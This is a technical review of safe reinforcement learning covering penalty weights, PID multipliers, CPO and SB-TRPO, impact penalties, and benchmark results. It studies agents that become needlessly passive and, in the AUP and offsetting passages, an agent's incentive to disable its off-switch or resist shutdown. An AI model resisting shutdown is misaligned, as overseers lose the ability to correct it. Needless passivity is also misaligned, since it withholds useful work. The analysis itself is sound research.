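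Errors in the predicted cost can also make training fail. Many algorithms train a second network to predict future cost and then choose actions that minimise λ times the prediction. In one test for *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), the predictions fell to about −800, although the true cost could only be between 0 and 100. The policy was therefore optimised for an impossible reduction in cost, and its return collapsed. The remedy was to forbid negative predictions.

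### PID control of the multiplier

The usual update adds up past violations, so λ keeps growing as long as the cost is above the limit. It therefore peaks when the cost falls back to the limit and a higher penalty is no longer needed. The cost continues to fall under this excessive penalty, and λ declines only as fast as the amounts by which the cost is under the limit add up. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023) describe the same two phases in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with many violations before λ takes full effect, then too much weight on the constraint once λ has grown too large.

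Control engineers know this pattern from thermostats and cruise control. They call a correction based on accumulated error *integral* control, and often add a *proportional* term and a *derivative* term to make a PID controller. Stooke and colleagues applied the idea to λ:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

- Δ is the current cost minus the limit. The proportional term K_P·Δ raises λ as soon as a violation occurs. When the cost is below the limit, Δ is negative and the term lowers λ at once.
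- I is the running sum of Δ, which the algorithm never lets fall below zero. With K_P and K_D set to zero, the formula reduces to the usual method, and K_I plays the part of η.
- ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost has fallen. The derivative term K_D·∂ can raise λ while the cost is still within the limit but climbing towards it.

The proportional term damps the swings, and the derivative term prevents the cost from overshooting the limit. The integral term is still needed because only it can hold λ above zero once the cost has settled at the limit.

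This also means that some violation is unavoidable. For example, the warehouse robot might have K_I = 10, K_P = 100 and no derivative term. After one fast round, λ jumps to 44 and the robot drives carefully. With the violation over, the proportional term vanishes, λ drops to 4, and the robot speeds up again. λ then moves to 48, 8, 52 and finally 12, where it settles. The robot drove fast in three rounds, the same number as without the proportional term, though never twice in a row. Holding λ at 12 requires a running sum of 1.2, whatever the value of K_P, so PID control can remove the excess swings above and below the limit but not the violations needed to build up that sum.

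A designer could shorten that phase by raising K_I, but this brings back the problem of η = 250. Stooke and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with K_I at 0.001 and at 0.1. The higher value removed the oscillations in cost, but λ swung between its extremes and the return fell. Adding a proportional term to the lower value damped most of the oscillation and kept λ steady enough for the robot to learn its task in every round.

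PID control helps less when the limit is zero. The proportional and derivative terms fall to zero when collisions stop, so λ can fall back from a sudden peak. But because Δ is never negative, the running sum never shrinks, so λ can't fall below K_I times that sum.

PID control is still in use, for instance in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026). Dai and colleagues object that it is sensitive to its three settings. They instead add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and starts to act shortly before the policy reaches the limit. Spoor and colleagues compared PID with the plain update and found that neither was consistently better. They set the derivative coefficient to zero, which they describe as the most common configuration, so many users omit the one term that anticipates a violation.

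### Constrained Policy Optimization and its recovery step

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm behind some of the robot cars that stayed away from the hazards, computes a new multiplier in each round, so an overshoot in one round doesn't carry over to the next. Each round, it searches for the policy with the highest predicted return among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit and stay in a *trust region*, meaning that their average KL divergence from the old policy is at most a small number δ. The trust region is needed because the predictions come from the old policy's experience and are reliable only for policies close to it.

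Achiam and colleagues proved that a CPO step cannot exceed the limit by more than √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes expected cost in any state. This bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows an excess of about 1,400 times ε.

When no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO takes a *recovery step*, which moves the policy in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest and ignores the reward. Recovery may take only a few rounds if the limit is 25 and the cost is 27. But if the limit is zero, a policy that has just started to learn will almost certainly be above it, and CPO may spend most of its training in recovery. Wagner and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the direction of each update with the direction that would increase reward. For CPO, the angle between the two was mostly around 90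 degrees or more, which means those updates left the reward roughly unchanged or reduced it.

They also constructed a small decision problem in which recovery blocks a safe and rewarding policy. We can picture it as a room with a prize inside. In the first state, the agent either enters the room or stays out. Entering brings a return of γ, which is a reward of 1 discounted by one step. Once inside, the agent acts either safely or unsafely, and the unsafe action may cause harm. The best policy is to enter and then act safely, which earns γ without risking harm.

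Suppose an untrained agent makes both choices at random. A recovery step reduces harm by making the agent both less likely to enter and less likely to act unsafely. It never increases the probability of entering, because the same update with that probability left unchanged would cause less harm and change the policy less. The return can therefore never exceed γ times the initial probability of entering. If both probabilities start at one half, the steps are very small and γ is close to 1, the probability of entering falls to about one third and stays there. The final policy is practically harmless but collects only about a third of the available reward.

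The agent also never leaves recovery. The KL divergence becomes infinite if a new policy gives zero probability to an action that the old one sometimes took. The probability of harm can therefore keep shrinking but never reach zero, so the agent never meets the limit and the reward never counts. This is a learning trap in the strict sense, since a better policy exists at the same limit. A positive limit would end the recovery phase in this example, because the agent would eventually get below it and could then start entering more often.

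The recovery step can also take reward into account. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) reduces cost while preserving the current return, if any policy within the cost limit can do so. Otherwise, it looks for a policy within the limit that loses as little return as possible. It also continues recovery until the cost is some way below the limit, so that ordinary learning can run longer before recovery is needed again.

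### Demanding only part of the possible reduction

*SB-TRPO*, the algorithm of Wagner and colleagues, has no recovery phase. In each round it estimates the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region could achieve. It then requires at least a fraction β of the reduction from the current cost to that minimum, and picks the policy with the highest return that meets this requirement. If the current cost is 20, the lowest achievable cost is 16 and β is 0.75, the next policy must have a cost of 17 or less. With β = 1, the method behaves like CPO with a cost limit of zero, except that when policies tie on cost, it picks the one with the highest return.

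In the room problem, an agent with β below 1 can meet the demand mainly by taking the unsafe action less often once inside. It can use the rest of its permitted change to enter more often, and entering becomes safer as the unsafe action becomes rarer.

Wagner and colleagues proved that this works in general for problems with finitely many states and actions, if each update is exact. The cost then converges to the lowest achievable value. If β is below 1, the return also converges to the highest value achievable at that cost. A sufficiently large fixed penalty selects the same policy, so this theorem doesn't guarantee useful work either.

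The practical version approximates the update by mixing two steps, one that would raise the reward as fast as possible and one that would lower the cost as fast as possible. It gives the cost step the smallest share that still achieves the required cost reduction. For instance, if the reward step would raise the cost by 1, the cost step would lower it by 4 and the required reduction is 3, the cost step gets a share of 80%. The proof for this version covers only sufficiently small steps, and it guarantees that the return won't fall only if lowering the cost doesn't work against the reward. It also assumes exact knowledge of both directions, which a network has to estimate from samples. On the hardest navigation tasks, the average cost was still about 18 at the end of training, whereas the idealised method converges to zero.

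### Should the limit be zero?

Most researchers train with a positive limit. In October 2026, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* still used the standard benchmarks' limit of 25 for all but one of its comparison methods. Dai and colleagues used limits from 3 to about 103, and Spoor and colleagues recommend limits between 5 and 400, depending on the task.

Wagner and colleagues reject setting a positive limit where any cost means a catastrophe, because such a limit explicitly permits some harm. They also argue that it confuses what the system must achieve with a setting that helps the algorithm. They estimate that the violation needed for learning to progress ranges from about 17 in the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 in the speed-limit and circle tasks. A number that varies so much with the task, and also with the algorithm and the network, can hardly express how much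 harm is tolerable.

The same estimates also support using a positive limit. If a robot must commit some violations to learn to navigate, a positive limit allows it to practise. It also lets λ fall after an overshoot, lets CPO leave recovery, and satisfies the condition in the duality theorem. To test the benefit, Wagner and colleagues raised the limit to 15 for the established algorithms. On the easier tasks, the robots became much less safe without gaining substantially more reward. On the harder ones, they gained modestly more reward but were clearly less safe. But by the researchers' own estimate, 15 is far above what the speed-limit and circle tasks require, so the poor result on those tasks is weak evidence about a well-chosen limit.

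Part of the disagreement depends on what the cost measures. Achiam and colleagues added the estimated probability of soon entering an unsafe state to their cost. A positive limit on such a measure can act as a safety margin, because coming close to danger counts toward the limit. A positive limit provides no such margin if every unit of cost is an injury.

The limit during training can also differ from the requirement for the finished system. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting, where violations hurt nobody. If so, their objection applies to the final policy, and a developer could start with a generous limit and lower it to zero as the robot improves. Similarly, *SB-TRPO* allows the current cost and requires only that it keep falling. For a robot that learns among people, early violations do real harm, and neither a positive limit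 nor *SB-TRPO* prevents them.

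## Penalties that treat inaction as the safe baseline

A designer can penalise a specific harm only after thinking of it. A warehouse robot might collide with something, spill paint, wedge a crate into a corner or block a fire exit, and no list of such harms would be complete. Researchers who study *side effects*, the unintended changes a system makes while doing its task, have therefore tried penalising change in general. They compare the world with what it would have been if the system had done nothing, and reduce the reward by a penalty that grows with the difference, so inaction incurs no penalty.

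Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of these methods as

reward − λ · d(current state, baseline state),

where the *baseline* is the do-nothing world and the *deviation measure* d gives the distance from it. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, this research uses inaction to measure impact, not to judge performance. An idle agent still earns no task reward. If λ is large enough, though, no task is worth its impact and the agent stays idle.

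*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), an early proposal, took as its baseline a world in which nobody had switched the AI on. To measure the difference from that baseline, it suggested tracking millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, because a powerful AI could hardly transform the world without disturbing some of them. Later researchers worked with simulated worlds small enough that they could compute the penalty.

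### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in *gridworlds*, simple simulated rooms made of squares.

| Baseline | The current world is compared with | Penalty for never acting | Bad incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The world at the start | Positive if the world changes by itself | Preventing changes that others cause |
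| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | Zero | Undoing its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action | Zero | Leaving its own messes in place |

In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Under the starting-state baseline, eaten sushi counts as a change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Under the inaction baseline, the agent then incurs a penalty for every step the vase is intact after the point when it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The agent does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call *offsetting*.

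Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. Each action incurs its penalty once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it later. Inaction also incurs no penalty in any state, including halfway through a task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopted the same baseline for these reasons.

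Comparing single steps misses delayed effects. Just after an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. The remedy is to simulate the world with the action and the world without it some way into the future, with the agent idle from then on, and compare the results.

### Two ways to measure change

*Relative reachability*, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for closing off possibilities. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks by a discount factor for each step needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The deviation is the average loss over all states s:

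d = average of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Suppose a room has ten states, all reachable if the robot stands still, and there is no discounting. Breaking a vase makes four of them unreachable, so the deviation is 0.4. If the route through the vase earns one point more than a harmless detour, the robot takes the detour whenever the penalty weight λ is above 2.5. Standing still keeps all ten states reachable, so its deviation is zero.

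*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, asks how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. As Turner explained to the podcast AXRP (2021), designers supply only a partial goal, such as crossing a room, that leaves out any mention of breaking things. They add a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the highest discounted total the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

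Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing. If the agent does nothing, each term subtracts a number from itself and the penalty is zero. Spilt paint gets in the way of many goals, so avoiding it probably also protects the goal the designers forgot to specify. Dividing the penalty by the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅) makes it independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

Relative reachability penalises only losses of ability, whereas AUP also penalises gains. When a human is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch greatly increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would permit it.

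The off-switch example also shows why the simulation has to look ahead. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on and the discount factor is 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Idling for one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so a one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1. Comparing with an agent that stays idle until shutdown gives a penalty of 250.

### Results in the gridworlds

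Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored behaviour from 0 for the undesired outcome to 1 for the ideal one, using a measure the agent never saw. In a room where the shortest path pushes a box irretrievably into a corner, an agent without a penalty scored 0, while agents with a relative reachability or AUP penalty scored close to 1. In the other two rooms, a penalty with the wrong baseline was worse than none. The unpenalised agent scored 0.8 in the sushi room, where relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0. In the vase room, discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0, compared with 0.98 for the unpenalised agent. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well in all three rooms.

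These scores come from the best of eight penalty weights λ between 0.1 and 300 for each method. They show how well each method can do with a well-chosen λ, but not how hard it is to find one.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds. Agents earned one point for completing the task and incurred a hidden penalty of 2 for causing the side effect. With λ = 0.67 and 30 random auxiliary rewards, AUP with lookahead reached the best outcome in all five gridworlds, while relative reachability with the inaction baseline did so in three. In the off-switch room, the best outcome was to leave the task unfinished, because the agent could reach the goal only by disabling the switch.

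In a version without lookahead, the agent never reached the goal if λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which no auxiliary reward is attainable, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1 and the final move earns 1 − λ. At λ = 1.1, the agent would not step onto the goal even in a room with no crates or people. When λ was small, the agent in the crate room began to cause side effects again.

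### The SafeLife sweeps

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a larger test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating cells in marked squares or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect its reward, and the side-effect score measures the damage to them. Some levels contain *spawners*, which keep producing random yellow cells.

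The training penalty was λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. This matches the inaction baseline only in levels where nothing moves by itself. The side-effect score instead compares the final board with the board that would have resulted without the agent. The table gives the share of the task completed, then the damage to green patterns as a fraction of the maximum. Both are averaged over 100 levels played ten times each.

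| λ | Creation, still | Removal, still | Creation, spawners | Removal, spawners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 48%, 0.35 | 76%, 0.27 | 48%, 0.27 | 76%, 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 48%, 0.33 | 70%, 0.21 | 39%, 0.22 | 70%, 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 42%, 0.21 | 70%, 0.19 | 29%, 0.23 | 29%, 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 26%, 0.13 | 49%, 0.12 | 3%, 0.07 | 1%, 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 27%, 0.13 | 53%, 0.10 | not reported | not reported |

In the still levels, λ = 1 meaningfully reduced damage while lowering task completion by six percentage points. Agents did almost no useful work at λ = 1.5 in the levels with spawners. The sweep doesn't show whether they stopped because the penalty outweighed the reward for every useful policy or because training failed to find a useful policy that was worth its penalty.

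The sushi problem returned at lower weights. In removal levels with spawners, damage to the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 without a penalty to 0.91 at λ = 0.5, because the agent destroyed new cells to restore the starting state. In a separate navigation task, λ = 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7% without reducing damage to green patterns, which rose slightly from 0.62 to 0.65. An idle agent would have left those patterns alone.

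In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, taken from a network that had learned to compress images of the game. In creation levels with spawners, the AUP agent earned 111% of an unpenalised agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. In easy creation levels without spawners, it also earned more reward, with 28% of the side effects. In removal levels, it matched the reward but avoided only a quarter of the side effects. In crowded creation levels, it earned less reward and caused 63% of the side effects. All tests used the levels the agents had trained on.

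Their sweep covered final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on the easy creation task. At 0.1, the agent kept 98% of the unpenalised return with just over half the side effects, a weaker result than in the first comparison on that task. At 0.5 it was more cautious, and as the weight rose further it stopped moving entirely. (These weights aren't comparable with those in the table, because the two penalties use different units.)

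A third set of sweeps, in Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more abrupt change. In removal levels with spawners, the penalty weight λ made little difference until it reached about 0.35. Performance then collapsed, but side effects fell only at higher weights, so in between the agents were worse on both performance and side effects. In creation levels, every trained agent scored below a dummy that did nothing. That ranking depends on the scoring formula, which gives 75 points for completing the whole task and subtracts 200 for maximum damage.

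### Starting from inaction and loosening

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues propose lowering the penalty weight λ until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough. They expect designers to get rewards wrong and correct them later. A correction can get an idle robot moving, but it can't repair equipment that a reckless one has broken. They interpret λ loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward might be, so a designer who knows little should start with a high λ.

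*Towards a New Impact Measure*, a blog post that introduced AUP, suggests measuring the agent's penalty in units of the impact of making one paperclip. The designer sets a budget as a multiple of that unit. Because utility in this scheme lies between 0 and 1, any action expected to exceed the budget scores worse than doing nothing.

Whether lowering λ is safe depends on the available plans and how the impact measure scores them. Suppose the warehouse robot has a careful plan with a return of 6 and an impact of 1, and a destructive plan with a return of 10 and an impact of 11. As λ falls, the robot switches from idling to the careful plan at λ = 6 and to the destructive plan only at λ = 0.4, so a wide range of λ produces careful work. But if the impact measure gives the destructive plan only 1.5, that plan becomes better than idling at λ = 6.67, before the careful plan does. The robot then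 switches directly from idling to the destructive plan, and no value of λ makes it choose the careful one.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe the same procedure but doubt that it is safe, because the AI might do nothing through a million small reductions and become dangerous at the next. Lindner and colleagues add that even if a safe range exists, a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may skip it. The sudden collapse in the removal sweep suggests that this could happen in practice.

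Turner and colleagues trained their successful SafeLife agents in the opposite direction, raising λ steadily from 0.001, because an agent that faces a large penalty from the start has no time to adapt and chooses inaction. A designer can combine the two approaches by raising λ from near zero within each training run and lowering its final value from one run to the next. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead adjusts λ during use, much as Lagrangian methods do during training, to hold bad outcomes to a target rate. This method requires some bad outcomes to occur, so it suits harms that people can tolerate occasionally.

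Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry is that an AI may be unable to do useful work without having a large impact, since even the news that it had done something could change economic policy. They suggest exempting the intended effect from the penalty. In one example, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for a laser that must deflect an asteroid. Each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses even if the AI gives the right coordinate, so giving it has little impact.

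### When the baseline is wrong

An impact penalty can also discourage harmless actions. In a chaotic environment, any movement eventually changes the weather, so every action looks like a large deviation from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent good at predicting consequences would be especially prone to inaction. They favour Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures; moving a chair, for example, may change next month's weather without making a storm any more likely.

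The size of a side effect is also a poor measure of its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it produces. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Raising λ can make the AI shut the plant down, but it can't make the AI prefer the harmless reaction.

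The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back, but it also removes the incentive to undo harmful effects. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind may then knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door behind it. Krakovna and colleagues later proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no such end state, that the reward could outweigh new side effects, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the side effects it should undo.

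The most serious problem arises when inaction is dangerous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing soon leads to a crash. Under the stepwise baseline, letting go of the wheel incurs no penalty, while steering incurs a large one because it changes the outcome so much. Raising λ therefore makes the crash more attractive, whereas a penalty on collisions would discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that the agent can spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the crash in the baseline would have spilt it anyway. Going back to the original inaction baseline doesn't help if the agent took over a car that was already moving.

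Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a safer default, such as following the road. Lindner and colleagues consider designing such defaults an open problem for any task that needs continuous control. For driving, the designer has to specify how the car should respond to bends, other cars and pedestrians. This requires much of the task-specific knowledge of harm that a general penalty on change was supposed to make unnecessary.

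## Experiments in simulated navigation and locomotion

SafeLife's agents moved on a grid, and the penalty counted every change. Research on cost limits mostly uses simulated robots that drive, push and balance under realistic physics, and assigns a cost only to specific harms. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended OpenAI's Safety Gym into a set of such tasks that has become a standard benchmark. The robot cars that avoided the hazards and the robot that hardly hopped both come from this benchmark.

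In the Goal task, a robot drives to a marked spot, which moves each time the robot arrives. In Push it has to move a box to the spot, in Button it has to touch whichever button is highlighted, and in Circle it follows a circle without leaving a safe zone. *Hazards* are patches of floor that add to the cost while the robot is on them, and *vases* are fragile objects that it shouldn't touch or move. Level 1 of the Goal task has eight hazards and one vase that doesn't count towards the cost. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases that do count. In the velocity tasks, robots such as the one-legged hopper get more reward for moving faster but incur a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed limit.

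### What a motionless robot would score

Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* contains the program code for the Goal reward, which lets us work out what a motionless robot would score. At each step, the reward is the distance by which the robot has moved closer to the goal, plus a bonus on arrival. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula with a bonus of 1:

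r_t = D_{t−1} − D_t, plus 1 on arrival,

where D is the distance to the goal. For any one goal, these differences add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. A robot that starts 2 units away and ends 3 units away scores −1, whatever route it took, and a robot that never moves scores exactly 0. Reaching a goal is worth the distance covered plus 1. Random points in the level 1 arena are about 1.6 units apart on average, so a goal there is worth roughly 2.5.

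A motionless robot should also have no cost in the Goal task, because the hazards and vases don't move and the code places objects at a minimum distance from each other. According to *Goal*, Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page for the task, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the robot can't end it early. The null policy therefore has a return of 0 and a cost of 0. The same holds in Push, which also rewards changes in distance. Some other tasks include *gremlins*, moving obstacles that could hit a stationary robot.

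Gymnasium, the software library that supplies the legged robots, gives the hopper 1 point for every step in which it remains "healthy" (roughly, upright) and ends the episode when it falls. The hopper also earns points for moving forward and loses a few for using its motors. If it balanced on the spot for 1,000 steps, it would earn about 1,000 points without breaking the speed limit, while a hopper that fell over at once would earn almost nothing. Balancing on one leg takes skill, so the hopper can't stand still just by sending no commands to its motors.

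### Twenty-five penalty weights on eight tasks

In the March 2026 version of their study, Spoor and colleagues trained robots on four level 1 navigation tasks and four velocity tasks. For each task, they tested 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, each about 21% larger than the one before. They also trained robots to meet two cost limits per task, with λ fixed at a value chosen from the sweep, adjusted by the plain update rule or adjusted by PID control. With ten random seeds per setting, this made 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

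Only λ and the random seed varied within the sweep, so it measures the causal effect of λ. Return and cost both fell as λ rose, except over short ranges of λ in Push and the hopper task. The researchers suspect that smoothing noisy data caused these exceptions.

This λ differs from the fixed penalty per collision in the warehouse example. In each round of training, Spoor and colleagues rescaled the learning signal from the cost to the same strength as the signal from the reward, then weighted the two in the ratio λ to 1. At λ = 10, the cost signal has ten elevenths of the weight even when there is hardly any cost left to remove, whereas the influence of a fixed penalty would fade as violations became rare. The sweep may therefore exaggerate how much useful work robots give up at high λ.

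The table shows average return, then average cost, for robots trained to meet a limit in three of the navigation tasks.

| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Plain update | PID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8, 25.5 | 22.8, 25.5 | 24.7, 30.8 |
| Button | 10 | 0.3, 11.4 | 0.5, 7.8 | 3.8, 15.6 |
| Button | 25 | 3.8, 14.1 | 5.6, 26.7 | 5.4, 24.9 |
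| Push | 10 | 0.9, 11.9 | 0.6, 8.9 | 2.0, 10.7 |
| Push | 25 | 5.0, 28.1 | 4.4, 25.4 | 5.5, 20.4 |

In the Goal task, a return of 23 corresponds to about nine goals per episode and a return of 6 to two or three. In Button and Push, the robots that kept to the cost limit of 10 moved around among the hazards but did almost no useful work. In Push, for example, the robots trained with the plain update had a cost of 8.9, which a motionless robot would not have incurred.

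The limit doesn't fully explain this loss of return. Suppose an operator takes the Push robot trained with the plain update at a limit of 25, runs it in 35% of episodes and leaves it off in the rest. The average cost would be 8.9 and the average return 1.5. Training at the limit of 10 produced the same cost but a return of only 0.6. In the Goal task, the same method gives a return of 8.1, compared with 6.6 for the robots trained to the stricter limit, although that gap is small enough to be partly chance. A policy that was optimal under the stricter limit would earn at least as much return as this mixture, so at least part of the lost return was a failure of learning.

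### What the frontier slopes show

Spoor and colleagues plotted return against cost for the 25 values of λ to estimate each task's Pareto frontier. The frontier's slope shows how restrictive a cost limit is. In Circle, the frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, so tightening the limit from 150 to 50 reduces return only a little, while tightening it from 20 to 5 reduces it a lot. In Button, the slope is roughly constant. The hopper's frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

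These curves show what one learning algorithm, PPO, achieved on each task. Preliminary runs with another algorithm, SAC, produced curves of different shapes. A steep section may therefore mean that the task forces a hard choice between reward and safety, or that PPO is bad at finding careful policies.

The slopes help explain why no method of setting λ was best everywhere. All three methods missed their target costs, and the effect of a miss depends on the slope. In Circle with a limit of 25, the fixed λ produced a cost of only 4.8, yet its return of 45.2 was close to the 46.1 that PID achieved at a cost of 23.4. In Goal with a limit of 10, PID's return was 16 points higher than the plain update's, but its cost was 18 units higher and almost three times the limit. Among the methods that stayed within the limit, the plain update was best for Goal at 10 and PID was best for Push at 25. In Goal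 at 25, all three methods exceeded the limit.

The two update rules also had different settings. The plain update used a learning rate of 0.035, while the PID controller's integral term had a coefficient of 0.0001, so by the paper's formulas an accumulated violation moves λ 350 times less under PID. When the cost exceeds the limit by 17, the integral term adds only 0.0017 to λ per round, or about 3 over all 1,750 rounds of training. PID's high cost in the Goal task may mean only that λ had not yet risen enough. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single PID configuration, so their comparison doesn't show how well PID could perform with better settings.

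### Performance when no violation is allowed

Wagner and colleagues tested their algorithm, SB-TRPO, against ten established ones with the cost limit at zero. They used the harder level 2 versions of the navigation tasks, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the previous table. They report the share of episodes without a violation and a *safe reward*, which is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The next table gives some of their results for the Goal task with the Point robot, which can only turn and push itself forwards or backwards, and includes a calculated row for a motionless robot.

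| Policy | Episodes without violation | Safe reward | Plain return | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motionless (calculated) | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 | −2.5 | 8.7 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 17 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 | 6.5 | 88 |

A motionless robot beats CPO and C-TRPO on every measure. Across Goal and Push, with two types of robot in each, the ten established algorithms produced 40 average safe rewards, of which 26 were negative, three of them practically zero. In all 26 cases, a motionless robot would have scored higher and caused no violations, so the algorithms had learned behavior worse than inaction.

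The reward formula implies that the C-TRPO robots ended up on average at least 2.5 units farther from the goal than they began. Since random points in the level 2 arena are about 2 units apart, many of the robots probably left the area where the objects lie. The recovery steps of CPO and C-TRPO ignore reward, so nothing in those steps discourages a robot from retreating. The policies also add random variation to every action, with the same spread in every state. A robot that tries to stay still next to a hazard may therefore drift into it, and driving away removes that risk. This could explain why retreating was easier to learn than stopping.

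The safe reward also favours retreating robots, because a violation replaces a negative return with zero, which improves the score. This is why CPO's safe reward is slightly better than its plain return.

SB-TRPO clearly did more useful work than CPO, but still not much. A goal in the level 2 arena is worth about 3 points, so a return of 2.4 means the robot reached less than one goal per episode on average. About a third of its episodes included a violation. None of the trained policies meets the requirement of zero violations in the Goal task, though a motionless robot does. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining SB-TRPO with additional safeguards when a robot is in use.

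CPO's higher safety is still not a reason to prefer it. An operator could match CPO's 86% of episodes without violation by running the SB-TRPO robot in 44% of episodes and leaving it switched off in the rest, with a safe reward of 0.7 instead of −1.3. When Wagner and colleagues varied β, SB-TRPO's demand for cost reduction, between 0.6 and 0.9, reward fell almost linearly as safety rose. Switching a robot off at random also produces a linear trade-off, so it would be a useful minimum standard for the more cautious settings.

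The evidence that CPO was needlessly passive is more direct in one of the easier tasks, where a robot car had to follow a circle. Both CPO and SB-TRPO avoided violations in 99% of episodes, but CPO's safe reward was 0.96 and SB-TRPO's was 7.5, so the safety requirement can't explain CPO's low score.

### Inflated estimates of cost

A robot can also become passive because it overestimates the harm its actions would cause. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. Since the model may be wrong, the agent multiplies the model's uncertainty about each action by a *penalty scale*, κ, and adds the result to the action's predicted cost. Raising κ makes the agent predict more danger from unfamiliar actions, whereas raising λ makes it give more weight to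 the danger it predicts.

The researchers compared fixed penalty scales of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 on a running robot with a speed limit and on a racing car that should never skid. The agents often violated their limits at 0 and 0.1, and mostly failed to learn the task at 10. The failure at 10 is partly due to the planning method, which ignores reward and picks the plans with the lowest predicted cost when too few candidates seem to meet the limit. At that scale, unfamiliar plans have a high predicted cost, so the agent avoids them and never gathers the data that would make the model more certain.

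In a small grid world, Ma and colleagues could calculate the optimal policy and measure how much return the agents lost. Agents with a fixed positive penalty scale κ got less than the optimal return. Agents without an uncertainty penalty approached the optimum but violated the limit most often during training. The researchers' method, which raises or lowers κ according to the actual cost, came close to the optimum without a violation in any of 100 random grid worlds.

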